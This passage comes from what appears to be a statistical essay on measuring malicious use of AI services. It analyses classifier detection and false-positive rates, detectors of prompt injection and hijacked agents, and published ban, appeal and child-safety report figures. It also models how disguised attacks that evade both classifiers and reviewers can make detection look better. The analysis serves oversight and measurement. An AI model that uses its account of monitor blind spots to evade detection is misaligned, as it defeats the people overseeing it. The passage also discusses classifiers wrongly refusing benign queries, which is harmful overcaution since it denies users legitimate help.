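These counts can't be used to estimate prevalence. A honeypot has no ordinary users, so there is no benign traffic to compare the attacks with. The number of sessions also depends on how many decoys the researchers run and how attackers configure their software. If the two addresses had sent half as many prompts, GreyNoise's total would have fallen by 44% with the same number of attackers. A reviewer who judged the prompts by their text would also mark nearly all of them benign.

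The honeypots show that people are looking for access that belongs to someone else. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) explains that an exposed Ollama server accepts requests to run, download, copy and delete models. *OllamaDrama* (2026) adds that Ollama can forward requests to cloud models. If an intruder abused such a server, the abuse would appear either in a commercial provider's logs under the server owner's name or in no provider's logs.

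### Public collections of conversations

Outside researchers can't sample a provider's logs, so they often turn to public collections. The two best known are WildChat, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both have unusual contributors. WildChat's contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. This offer attracted people who wanted a free or anonymous chatbot, and presumably put off those with something serious to hide.

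Filtering a dataset before release also changes the mix of requests in it. The openly available version of WildChat leaves out conversations that automated tools marked as toxic. A rate of hateful or sexual requests calculated from it would be far too low, but a politely worded request for a phishing email could easily have passed the filter. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes flagged messages and labels them.

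LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from a demonstration of the Vicuna chatbot and from Chatbot Arena, held between April and August 2023. People went there to test models, and trying to break a model's rules is an obvious way to do that. They also copied each other. Zeng and colleagues found that 37.4% of the messages their text patterns flagged were exact duplicates of earlier flagged messages. The jailbreak patterns matched 6,403 messages but only 2,199 different texts. The researchers warn against treating their rates as base rates for deployed services. Separately, their detectors missed some abuse.

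The rates also varied widely between models on the same site. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged harassment or hate in 0.20% of users' first messages to one model and 7.03% of those to another. Because users sent these messages before the model had replied, Zeng and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the users each model attracted, with base and "uncensored" models attracting the most hostile ones. A provider that borrowed a rate from the collection would therefore have to decide which model's users most resembled its own, and that choice could change its estimate by a factor of 35.

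These collections probably overstate casual rule-breaking and understate organised abuse. A fraudster who needs thousands of messages would normally use an API and has no reason to donate the transcripts to researchers. The collections are useful for studying how people phrase jailbreaks and for testing detectors.

### Putting bounds on what is missing

If a provider knows what share of its traffic it can't observe, it can at least calculate the range of possible prevalences:

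overall prevalence = observed share × observed prevalence + unobserved share × unobserved prevalence

In the earlier example, the provider can't see 2,000,000 of its 10,000,000 conversations and finds a prevalence of 0.1125% in the rest. Assuming for now that this figure is exact, the overall prevalence is between 0.09%, if none of the unseen conversations are malicious, and 20.09%, if all of them are. The gap between these limits always equals the unobserved share of traffic, here 20 percentage points, however many conversations the provider labels.

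It is implausible that every bank and hospital customer is a criminal, so the provider can reasonably add an assumption. The table shows the estimated total under different assumptions. The true total is 10,000.

| What the provider assumes or knows about unseen traffic | Malicious conversations in total | Overall prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,000 to 2,009,000 | 0.09% to 20.09% |
| Its prevalence is at most ten times that of the rest | 9,000 to 31,500 | 0.09% to 0.32% |
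| The classifier flags 10,800 conversations and catches at least 40% of abuse | 9,000 to 36,000 | 0.09% to 0.36% |
| The same, and reviewers confirm 800 of the flags | 9,800 to 11,000 | 0.098% to 0.11% |

The third row is possible because the real-time classifiers, according to Anthropic, still run on all traffic, including traffic under zero retention. Anthropic can therefore count flags even where it stores no text. If the classifier catches at least 40% of malicious conversations, the unseen traffic contains at most 10,800 ÷ 0.4 = 27,000 of them. This limit holds whatever the false positive rate is, since false flags would only lower the estimate.

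The last row requires someone to keep and read the flagged conversations, as Bedrock's terms allow for Fable traffic. With 800 confirmed cases, the unseen traffic contains at least 800 malicious conversations and at most 800 ÷ 0.4 = 2,000. Flagged traffic alone is a poor basis for an estimate, but combining it with a good sample of the rest can make the range very narrow.

The 40% is still an assumption. It is half the classifier's sensitivity in the running example, which leaves a margin for attackers who disguise their requests. The provider can't check it on the unseen traffic, because it has already deleted the unflagged conversations it would need to label. If the classifier caught only 5% of the abuse in that traffic, the upper limit in the last row would rise from 11,000 to 25,000.

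Sampling error widens every range. With 105,000 randomly chosen conversations from the observed traffic labeled, the 95% interval for the number of malicious conversations in that traffic is about 7,400 to 10,600. Using 7,400 for the lower limit and 10,600 for the upper limit changes the third row's range to 0.07% to 0.38%.

This calculation uses shares of conversations, so it works only for traffic whose volume the provider knows. It can include customers with zero retention, because the provider still bills them, but it can't include misuse on other companies' services or on self-hosted models.

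## How a wrong denominator distorts detection rates

An uncertain total makes every statistic calculated from it uncertain. In the last and narrowest case of the previous section, the provider knew that its service had between 9,800 and 11,000 malicious conversations a day. Its classifier catches 8,000 of them, so its detection rate is between 73% and 82%. That range is narrow enough for most purposes, but most totals are far less certain.

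### Detection rates

Take a second service that also handles 10,000,000 conversations a day but has a stricter classifier, which flags only 0.05% of them. Reviewers find that a fifth of the flags are right, so the abuse it catches is 0.01% of traffic, or 1,000 conversations. The detection rate is

detection rate = flag rate × precision ÷ prevalence

| True prevalence | Malicious conversations | Missed | Detection rate |
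|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125% | 1,250 | 250 | 80% |
| 0.02% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

The flags and the reviewers' verdicts on them are the same in all three rows. They show that prevalence is at least 0.01%, because the provider can't have caught more abuse than there was, but they provide almost no evidence of how much higher it might be.

If the provider's estimate of the total has a relative error e (0.25 if it is 25% too high, −0.25 if it is 25% too low), then

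reported detection rate = true detection rate ÷ (1 + e)

Underestimating the total amount of malicious traffic distorts the detection rate more than overestimating it by the same percentage. If the true rate is 40%, a total that is 50% too high gives a rate of 27%, while one that is 50% too low gives 80%. At 60% too low, the provider would report that it catches everything. Abuse that reviewers don't recognise makes the total too low and the detection rate too high, while false positives among their labels have the opposite effect.

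Chance errors need an interval. Let r be the standard error of each quantity as a fraction of its estimate. If the provider measures the two quantities independently, then approximately

r for the detection rate = √(r² for caught abuse + r² for total abuse)

and the 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by exp(1.96r) to the estimate multiplied by it. Suppose the provider reviews 1,000 flags and finds 200 correct, which gives an r of 6% for caught abuse. It also labels 128,000 random conversations and finds 16 malicious ones, which gives a prevalence of 0.0125% and an r of 25%. The estimated detection rate is 80%, with an interval from 48% to 133%. Rates above 100% are impossible, so all the provider has learned is that it catches at least about half. Reviewing more flags would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty is in the denominator.

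A better method is to estimate the missed abuse separately and use

detection rate = 1 ÷ (1 + missed ÷ caught)

which can't exceed 100%. The stratified sample described earlier does this, and its interval for the running example was roughly 73% to 87%. Treating the caught and total figures as independent would give 71% to 91%. That is too wide, because an error in the number caught also appears in the total and partly cancels out.

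The numerator and denominator also have to count the same thing. Suppose the running example's classifier catches 3,800 of the 4,000 clearly harmful conversations, and reviewers confirm only flags of that kind. The detection rate for clearly harmful conversations is 95%. Dividing the same 3,800 by the 10,000 conversations with harmful intent gives 38%, and dividing it by a total that includes all dual-use conversations gives 19%. Differences in coverage can cause the same problem. If a classifier runs on all traffic but the provider can sample only stored traffic, dividing all 8,000 catches by the 9,000 malicious conversations in the stored traffic gives 89% instead of 80%.

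### When a flag rate stands in for a false positive rate

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a new version of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop Claude from giving out dangerous information about weapons. The researchers tested it on a month of live requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect users, a method called shadow deployment. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with a reported 0.38% for its predecessor. The paper calls this a flag rate but also presents the reduction as an improvement in false positives.

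This works as an upper bound. The flag rate is an average of the sensitivity and the false positive rate, weighted by how common malicious and benign queries are. As long as the classifier flags malicious queries at a higher rate than benign ones, the false positive rate can't exceed the flag rate. So the system would have refused at most 0.05% of benign queries, or one in 2,000. A company that mainly wants to know how often it refuses ordinary customers may need only this figure, which it can get without labelling any queries.

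Whether the bound is also a good estimate depends on how much real abuse is among the flags:

false positive rate = (flag rate − caught abuse as a share of traffic) ÷ (1 − prevalence)

At a flag rate of 0.05%, the false positive rate would be about 0.04% if a fifth of the flags were right and 0.005% if nine-tenths were. The flag rate is closest to the false positive rate when the classifier is bad. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Presumably almost none of those people were after weapons, so 44% was very nearly the false positive rate. As a classifier improves, real detections make up more of its flags. If caught abuse is 0.01% of traffic, it accounts for about 3% of the flags at a flag rate of 0.38% and 20% at 0.05%. A perfect classifier's flag rate would equal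 the prevalence of abuse, and treating it as a false positive rate would count every correct flag as an error.

The flag rate doesn't show how much abuse the classifier misses. A classifier that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of 0%, no matter how much abuse it missed. The rate also depends on the threshold, which developers choose. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for several of the systems they compared to flag 0.1% of WildChat, one of the public collections of conversations described earlier. A rate chosen this way reflects the developer's tolerance for refusals at least as much as users' behavior.

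The comparison with 0.38% is weaker than it looks because the two figures measure different things. Sharma and colleagues measured how much adding the classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, and found a rise of 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The newer figure is the share of individual queries that the classifiers flag, including any that the model would have refused by itself. Cunningham and colleagues also report a per-query refusal rate of 0.073% for the older type of system, in a table that compares four designs. By that measure, the new system reduced refusals by about a third, not by 87%. Two intermediate designs in that table had even lower refusal rates, 0.038% and 0.036%.

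Later accounts also described the 0.38% increase more definitely than the original did. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the original research, reported no statistically significant increase in the refusal rate with the classifiers. A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* described it as an increase in refusals of "harmless queries". United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* converted it to roughly one in 260 legitimate queries incorrectly flagged. When abuse is rare, changing the denominator from all traffic to legitimate queries barely affects the rate. The larger assumption is that all 19 extra refusals were mistakes. That may well be close to the truth, but a refusal count can't establish it.

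Even a correct overall rate averages over very different users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable for chemistry queries. If the 0.04% in the example above fell entirely on a subject that makes up 1% of traffic, the classifier would refuse 4% of benign queries on that subject. Anthropic expected and accepted this effect from its biology safeguards when it launched Claude Fable 5.

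A change in the rules can also change the false positive rate. Anthropic described the 60% cut in cybersecurity flags that came with Fable 5.1 as a cut in false positives. But flags on requests to look for software vulnerabilities were correct under the old rules, and they count as false positives only if we judge the old classifier by the new rules.

### Precision and the base-rate fallacy

The base-rate fallacy is judging what a positive result means without considering how rare the condition is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson's longer version of the 1999 paper discussed earlier, illustrates it with a medical test. The test gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because among a million people the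 test would identify 99 of the 100 who are sick but also give a positive result for about 10,000 who are healthy.

In odds, the calculation takes one line:

correct flags per false flag = (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate) × (malicious items per benign item)

The classifier in the running example flags 80% of malicious conversations and 0.5% of benign ones, a ratio of 160. With one malicious conversation for every 999 benign ones, it produces 0.16 correct flags for every false one, which gives the 13.8% precision stated at the start. Axelsson therefore recommends comparing false alarms with the number of intrusions a system should detect, rather than with the number of false alarms it could have raised.

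Axelsson notes that the fallacy also applies in reverse to items without an alarm. In the running example, 99.98% of unflagged conversations are benign. A classifier that flagged nothing would score 99.9% on the same measure, so 99.98% is less impressive than it would look in a safety report.

Two evaluations from 2026 show how much the denominator matters for AI systems. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that use the record of an agent's tool use to recognize when an injection has already taken it over. They reviewed eleven earlier evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, far more than one would expect in real use.

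The table shows one detector from each study. Shire and Kim report their detector's precision at 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and Abbasi and colleagues report theirs at 2% and 0.1%. The other figures follow from the same formula.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Precision, prompt-injection detector | Precision, hijacked-agent detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 80% |
| 10% | 89.3% | 31% |
| 2% | 60% | 7.6% |
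| 1% | 43.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 7.0% | 0.4% |

Each detector is the same in every row. The first detector's sensitivity is about 75 times its false positive rate, and the second's is about 4 times. Both look usable in a test where half the inputs are attacks. When only 0.1% of inputs are attacks, the first raises 13 false alarms for every attack it catches, and the second raises about 250. All of these figures are calculated from error rates measured on test data, and no one counted them in traffic where attacks were that rare.

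If a provider calculates precision this way using the wrong prevalence, its estimate will be off by nearly the same factor, at least when precision is low. For example, if it believes that 1% of inputs are attacks but the true share is 0.1%, it will expect 43% of the first detector's alarms to be real when only 7% are.

Precision also depends on which benign cases are tested. The hijacked-agent detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At 2% prevalence, its precision was 11.7% when all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were hard negatives. The 7.6% in the table is for a benign group in which 27% were hard negatives. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitoring prompt, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the monitor. Its precision at 2% prevalence was 32%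 on one benchmark and 5% on another.

Shire and Kim's detector wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary benign prompts, but 31% of benign prompts, taken from public collections, that touched on security or on how models follow instructions. They warn that the 31% figure comes from a stress test and doesn't predict the rate on any real service. But if even 5% of a service's benign prompts were like those in the stress test, the detector's precision at a prevalence of 0.1% would drop from 7% to about 3%.

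A detector that produces no false positives in testing can still be imprecise in use. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector that read the full text of each session and flagged none of 825 benign ones. They calculate from this that its precision would be at least 77% if 2% of sessions were malicious. If only 0.1% were malicious, that lower bound would fall to about 15%, because 825 sessions are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 0.4%.

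A provider can measure precision by reviewing a sample of its flags, without knowing the prevalence. But precision is a poor measure of how good the classifier is, because it also depends on how much abuse there was that day. In the running example, the same classifier's precision would rise from 13.8% to 24% if abuse doubled and fall to 7% if abuse halved.

### Rates that count only detected abuse

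Some detection statistics avoid the unknown total by leaving undetected abuse out of the denominator. Facebook's proactive rate, described in the first section, is the best-known example:

proactive rate = found by the system first ÷ (found by the system first + found through user reports)

The rate is circular because abuse must be detected before it can count as missed. If users get tired of reporting abuse and stop, the second term in the denominator shrinks, and the rate rises toward 100% even if detection hasn't improved.

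To turn a proactive rate into a detection rate, we need to know what share of the abuse that the system misses is later reported by users:

caught ÷ missed = reporting share × proactive rate ÷ (1 − proactive rate)

With a proactive rate of 97%, the system catches 76% of all abuse if users report a tenth of what it misses, but only 24% if they report a hundredth. For hate speech on a social network, a user survey might help estimate the share of missed abuse that users report. For a chatbot, that share is probably close to zero, since abusers rarely report themselves. A chatbot provider could therefore publish a proactive rate of nearly 100% even with a very poor classifier.

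Test sets built from past detections have the same flaw. Suppose the provider in the running example tests a new classifier on the 8,000 malicious conversations that the old one caught. The new one catches 95% of these but only 10% of the 2,000 that the old one missed. It scores 95% on the test, but its true detection rate is 78%, slightly worse than the old classifier's 80%.

A wrong denominator is harder to notice in a system with several stages. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a lightweight first stage screened all traffic and passed about 5.5% of it to a more compute-intensive second stage. Suppose a similar system handles the running example, and its first stage passes on 8,400 of the 10,000 malicious conversations. If the second stage flags 8,000 of those, it detects 95% of the malicious conversations it receives. The whole system detects only 80%, because its denominator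 includes the 1,600 malicious conversations that never reached the second stage.

A provider that looks for missed abuse only just below its classifier's threshold can overestimate its detection rate, because the classifier may have scored the missed abuse far lower. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three published prompt-injection detectors, each with a threshold that let it flag about 1% of ordinary benign prompts. The detectors gave the attacks they missed an average attack probability of 1% or less. A review of borderline cases would find few misses like these, because they sit among the most innocent-looking traffic.

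### When evasion looks like progress

A trend can mislead even when the method stays the same. Suppose reviewers in the running example can at first recognise all malicious conversations in a random sample. Then some attackers learn to disguise their requests well enough to fool both the reviewers and the classifier. This affects 3,000 of the 10,000 malicious conversations, half of which the classifier was already missing.

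| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 8,000 | 6,500 |
| Missed, but recognisable to reviewers | 2,000 | 500 |
| Recognisable to neither | 0 | 3,000 |
| Measured prevalence | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Apparent detection rate | 80% | 93% |
| True detection rate | 80% | 65% |

The provider would see measured abuse fall by 30% and its detection rate rise by 13 points, and would probably credit its safeguards. Both changes come from the same 3,000 conversations, which dropped out of the denominator because the reviewers missed them, so neither figure confirms the other.

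The apparent detection rate rises here because we assumed, plausibly it seems, that the attackers who were already hardest to catch are more likely to adopt the new disguise. If the disguise had spread evenly among attackers, the classifier would flag 5,600 malicious conversations and miss 1,400 recognisable ones. The apparent rate would then stay at 80% while the true rate fell to 56%. Measured prevalence would fall to 0.07% in both cases.

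Detection rates can also go out of date even if attackers adopt no new disguises. In the earlier example of phishing and malware, the classifier's true detection rate fell from 80% to 65% when malware conversations tripled. The effect could be larger in practice. Across the detectors and types of attack that Biswas tested, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, although no detector's threshold changed.

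Better measurement can also make a classifier look worse. If the provider later trains its reviewers to recognise the disguise, measured prevalence goes back up to 0.10% and the apparent detection rate drops from 93% to 65%. To the public, this would look like a surge in abuse and a failing classifier, even though only the reviewers' ability to recognise abuse had changed. This gives a provider that worries about bad press a reason not to look too hard for abuse it has missed.

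As a partial check, the provider can keep a random sample from each period and have reviewers relabel the old samples once they know about new techniques. If they find more abuse in the "after" sample than they did the first time, the provider can correct the earlier figures and publish both versions. This works only for disguises that somebody has since uncovered, and it requires keeping conversations for longer than many retention rules allow.

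## What the published abuse figures support

No AI company appears to publish a detection rate for malicious use along with the total used to calculate it. Companies do publish counts of bans and reports to the authorities, and descriptions of selected cases. OpenAI has also published estimates of the share of users in distress, but not of the share who are malicious.

### Anthropic's banned accounts

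Anthropic's half-yearly figures go back to the second half of 2024. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
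| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The published abuse figures count accounts but don't include the total number of accounts. Anthropic says only, on a help page, that its average monthly users in the EU were well below 45 million, the number at which stricter EU rules apply. So we can't even calculate what share of accounts the company bans.

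The stated grounds for a ban have also changed. For the first period, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out forbidden uses. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its terms of service and supported regions policy. The count may therefore include a student who used Claude for homework from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. It isn't clear whether Anthropic began counting more kinds of bans or just described the existing count more fully.

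Any count of bans is the sum of correct and mistaken ones:

bans = accounts × prevalence × sensitivity + accounts × (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Prevalence is the share of accounts that break the rules, and sensitivity is the share of rule-breaking accounts that the company bans. A change in the count can come from any of the four quantities on the right, and Anthropic publishes none of them.

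Between the first two periods, for example, bans fell by 37%. Suppose the first period had 50 million accounts, of which 3% broke the rules, and Anthropic banned 70% of the rule-breakers and 0.1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, but they give 1.1 million bans. Each change below would reduce that count to 690,000.

| What changed | Accounts | Share breaking the rules | Share of rule-breakers banned | Rule-breakers missed |
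|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 million | 3% | 70% | 450,000 |
| Fewer accounts | 31 million | 3% | 70% | 280,000 |
| Less abuse | 50 million | 1.8% | 70% | 270,000 |
| Weaker detection | 50 million | 3% | 43% | 860,000 |
| Twice the accounts, much weaker detection | 100 million | 3% | 20% | 2,400,000 |

The number of missed rule-breakers varies by a factor of nine across the last four rows, although the number of bans is the same. Someone who knows how fast Claude was growing in early 2025 might be able to rule out the second row, but no one could do so from the ban count alone.

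The jump to 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 is just as hard to explain. Bans rose nearly eightfold, as they would if the number of accounts, the share breaking the rules and the share of rule-breakers caught had each doubled. Replacement accounts could also explain much of the increase. One of the reseller networks described earlier ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If Anthropic banned 20,000 of its accounts every day and the network replaced them each time, that network alone would add 3.6 million bans in six months.

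### Why overturned bans are not an error rate

Each of the last two columns of the first table gives the share of bans that were mistakes only under a strong assumption about who appeals. On the latest figures from Anthropic (2026), that share would be 0.37% under one assumption and 10.6% under the other.

If every overturned ban was a mistake, then

mistaken bans = overturned bans ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

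The share of bans that were mistaken would be 0.37% if every wrongly banned user appealed and won. It would be 10.6% if wrongly banned users were as likely to appeal as rightly banned ones and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 80% of them won, there would be 105,000 mistaken bans, or 0.9% of all bans. The true share could also be above 10.6%, for example if most wrongly banned users opened another account or switched to another chatbot instead of appealing.

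Some overturned bans may not have been mistakes, since a company can also overturn a ban to give a user a second chance. Appeals also lag behind bans, which matters when bans are rising fast.

The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled between the last two periods. This could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned more people for reasons that are easy to clear up, such as appearing to be in the wrong country. The increase doesn't show which of these happened, but it is a reason to ask Anthropic what changed.

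Even the true share of mistaken bans would give only the precision of the bans, not the number of abusive accounts Anthropic missed, because only banned users can appeal.

### Child-safety reports

AI companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organization that passes reports to the police. Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025, and 5,005 in the second half of 2025.

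The detection method changed during the eightfold rise. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) described only hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known abuse images. This method can't find new images, so the 613 could not include any. For the next period, Anthropic also listed classifiers, which can recognise images that nobody has catalogued.

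The latest figures make it doubtful that the classifiers caused the rise. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports, of which 12,614 came from hash matching, 2,018 from the classifier for new material, and 193 from other cases such as grooming. (These total 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't explain the other 254.) Hash matching alone therefore produced about 20 times as many reports as the 613 pieces of content a year earlier. If it had the same share of the 5,005, it would account for about 4,300 of them, seven times the earlier figure.

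So most of the rise probably came from something else, perhaps more uploads, a larger database of known images, or scanning in more places. The comparison is rough because the unit also changed from pieces of content to reports, and one report can cover several pieces.

According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, OpenAI sent 947 reports covering 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025. Reports rose 79-fold while content rose 23-fold, and neither count is a number of offenders. OpenAI explains in its notes on the 2025 figures that it may send several reports about the same user or image, and that the total includes follow-up reports on serious cases.

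OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, more than eight times Anthropic's number. The difference could come from more users, more images, more abuse or better detection. Google also publishes the number of reports it makes, but Ars Technica notes that the company doesn't specify what share relates to AI.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) contains the most detailed public data on malicious users of an AI service. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, and classifies each user's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Of the 832, 560 (67.3%) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, moving from machine to machine inside a network they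 had broken into.

The 67.3% is a share of only those accounts that Anthropic detected, banned for a cyber violation, and had enough detail on to match the user's activity to the catalogue. Anthropic's own summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), calls the 832 "just a subset" of the accounts the company banned in that period, but doesn't give the total number of cyber bans. For scale, Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts for all reasons in 2025.

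The third filter probably favors malware. Someone who builds a malicious program over many sessions leaves a much more detailed record than someone who asks a few questions about a target. Consistent with this, 80% of the 832 had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But we can't tell how large the effect is. If Anthropic had made 8,320 cyber bans, ten times as many, the share involving malware could be anywhere from 6.7% (if none of the others involved it) to 96.7% (if all did).

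The malware category also covers things most people wouldn't call malware. Guru and colleagues' examples include custom scripts and tools for managing accounts automatically, as well as code that injects itself into other programs.

The study has no data on hackers who don't use Claude or whom Anthropic didn't catch, so it can't support a claim that two-thirds of hackers use AI to write malware. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* is more careful, quoting Anthropic's note about the subset, but the data don't support its headline either. Guru and colleagues say that their risk scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed, so a high score is not evidence that an attack succeeded. The least skilled users in the study used almost as many techniques as the most skilled, an average of about 16 compared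 with 20, but everyone in the study had used AI, so it can't show what they could have done without it.

The study's claims about trends need similar care. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but they also see attackers asking for more help with activity inside networks they have already entered.

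Better detection could in principle explain the whole increase. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.5 to about 1.3. The study would show the same rise with no change in the attackers if Anthropic had become 2.5 times as likely to catch and document a higher-risk user, and no more likely to catch a low-risk one. An improvement that large and selective may be unlikely, but the data on the 832 accounts can't rule it out.

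Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. This may well be true, but a change in the mix of 832 selected accounts doesn't show it. A repeat of the study would be even harder to interpret. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users, so a new sample would probably contain more of them even if their number hadn't grown.

The study is much better evidence of what some attackers do than of how much traffic is malicious. It found 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, so at least that many did, regardless of how the sample was selected.

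### Threat reports

Threat reports describe individual operations that were deliberately selected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel ones the company has found. AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack in most of the report's cyber cases, but this could still be very rare in ordinary operations.

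In the same report, only one case, an instance of illicit distillation, involved Claude Fable or the related Mythos models. This is weak evidence that people rarely misuse Fable. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was available for less than three of those nine months. The model's safeguards may have stopped most attempts, or investigators may not have found them yet. The rule of three can't be used to set an upper limit on the rate of misuse either, because the report's cases don't come from a random sample.

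Investigators' findings depend partly on where they get their leads. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of scammers in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI would have been less likely to notice an equally large operation that used a messaging service that didn't share leads with it.

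Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks, or about two a month. A number this small probably depends as much on how many investigations the team can finish and publish as on how many networks exist.

If companies published what happened to outside leads, those leads could be more useful than the case counts. For example, if partners told a provider about 50 operations and its own systems had already flagged 30 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of about 60% for operations that outsiders notice. The rate for quieter operations would probably be lower, for the same reasons that two overlapping lists can mislead in capture-recapture.

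### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

Of these figures, OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of users in distress come closest to a stated prevalence. They include a numerator, a unit and, for users, a period of one week.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% |

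In the suicide row, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. This difference may be why the share of users is only three times the share of messages in that row, compared with seven and five times in the others. Because the definitions differ, the two figures can't show how many such messages a suicidal user sends.

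The rows also overlap, since one user can show more than one sign, so the share of users with at least one of the three is between 0.15% and 0.37%.

Because of rounding, a published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, a threefold range, even before counting detection errors. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its system has to tolerate some false positives, but it gives no error rates or intervals for the estimates. It also doesn't say whether it corrected the estimates for false positives or whether they are flag rates, like the trigger rate of Claude Fable 5. If they are flag rates, a false positive rate of 0.005% would account for about half of the messages in the first row.

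OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the model's responses were desirable. That figure doesn't measure how reliably anyone can recognise a user in distress.

The page also contains test results that can't be combined with the prevalences. For example, GPT-5 behaved as desired in 91% of a set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty and warns that error rates on them don't represent average traffic. Multiplying the other 9% by the share of users in the table therefore would not give the share of users who get a bad response.

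### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Before the detailed rules existed, Wei and colleagues called the word "accuracy" vague. In its everyday sense, the share of decisions that are correct, accuracy is also nearly useless for judging moderation of rare abuse, as their crude keyword filter showed.

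The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) made the requirement more specific. Since July 2025, services have had to use a template to report accuracy, precision and recall, with separate rows for each moderation system, and describe how they calculated them. They must also report a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views. This nearly requires them to report prevalence, though views are a poor unit for chatbots.

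The template's wording could undo much of this, because it specifies the three indicators "for automatically removed content", which a service could read as an instruction to check only what it removed. The table shows the results under each reading if the provider in the running example removed every conversation its classifier flagged.

| Indicator | Calculated on all traffic | Calculated on removed conversations only |
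|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 13.8% |
| Precision | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| Recall | 80% | 100% |

Recall is always 100% on the second reading, because the removed conversations don't include abuse that the classifier missed. Readers need the description of the method to tell which version they are looking at. The instructions for these indicators don't call for a confidence interval.

The short overview in Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and gives no accuracy or error rate. Any such figures would be in the accompanying templates. Anthropic says that the template format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai and that it filled in the templates as far as was practicable. The report covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law, so any error rate it gave would not apply to the API.

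OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* also omits the figures, which are in the templates, but it explains how to read them. OpenAI counts warnings to users as "suspensions", so the suspension count includes people who never lost access. It counts removing a piece of content and closing the account as two actions. OpenAI warns that the data may not be comparable between services or periods.

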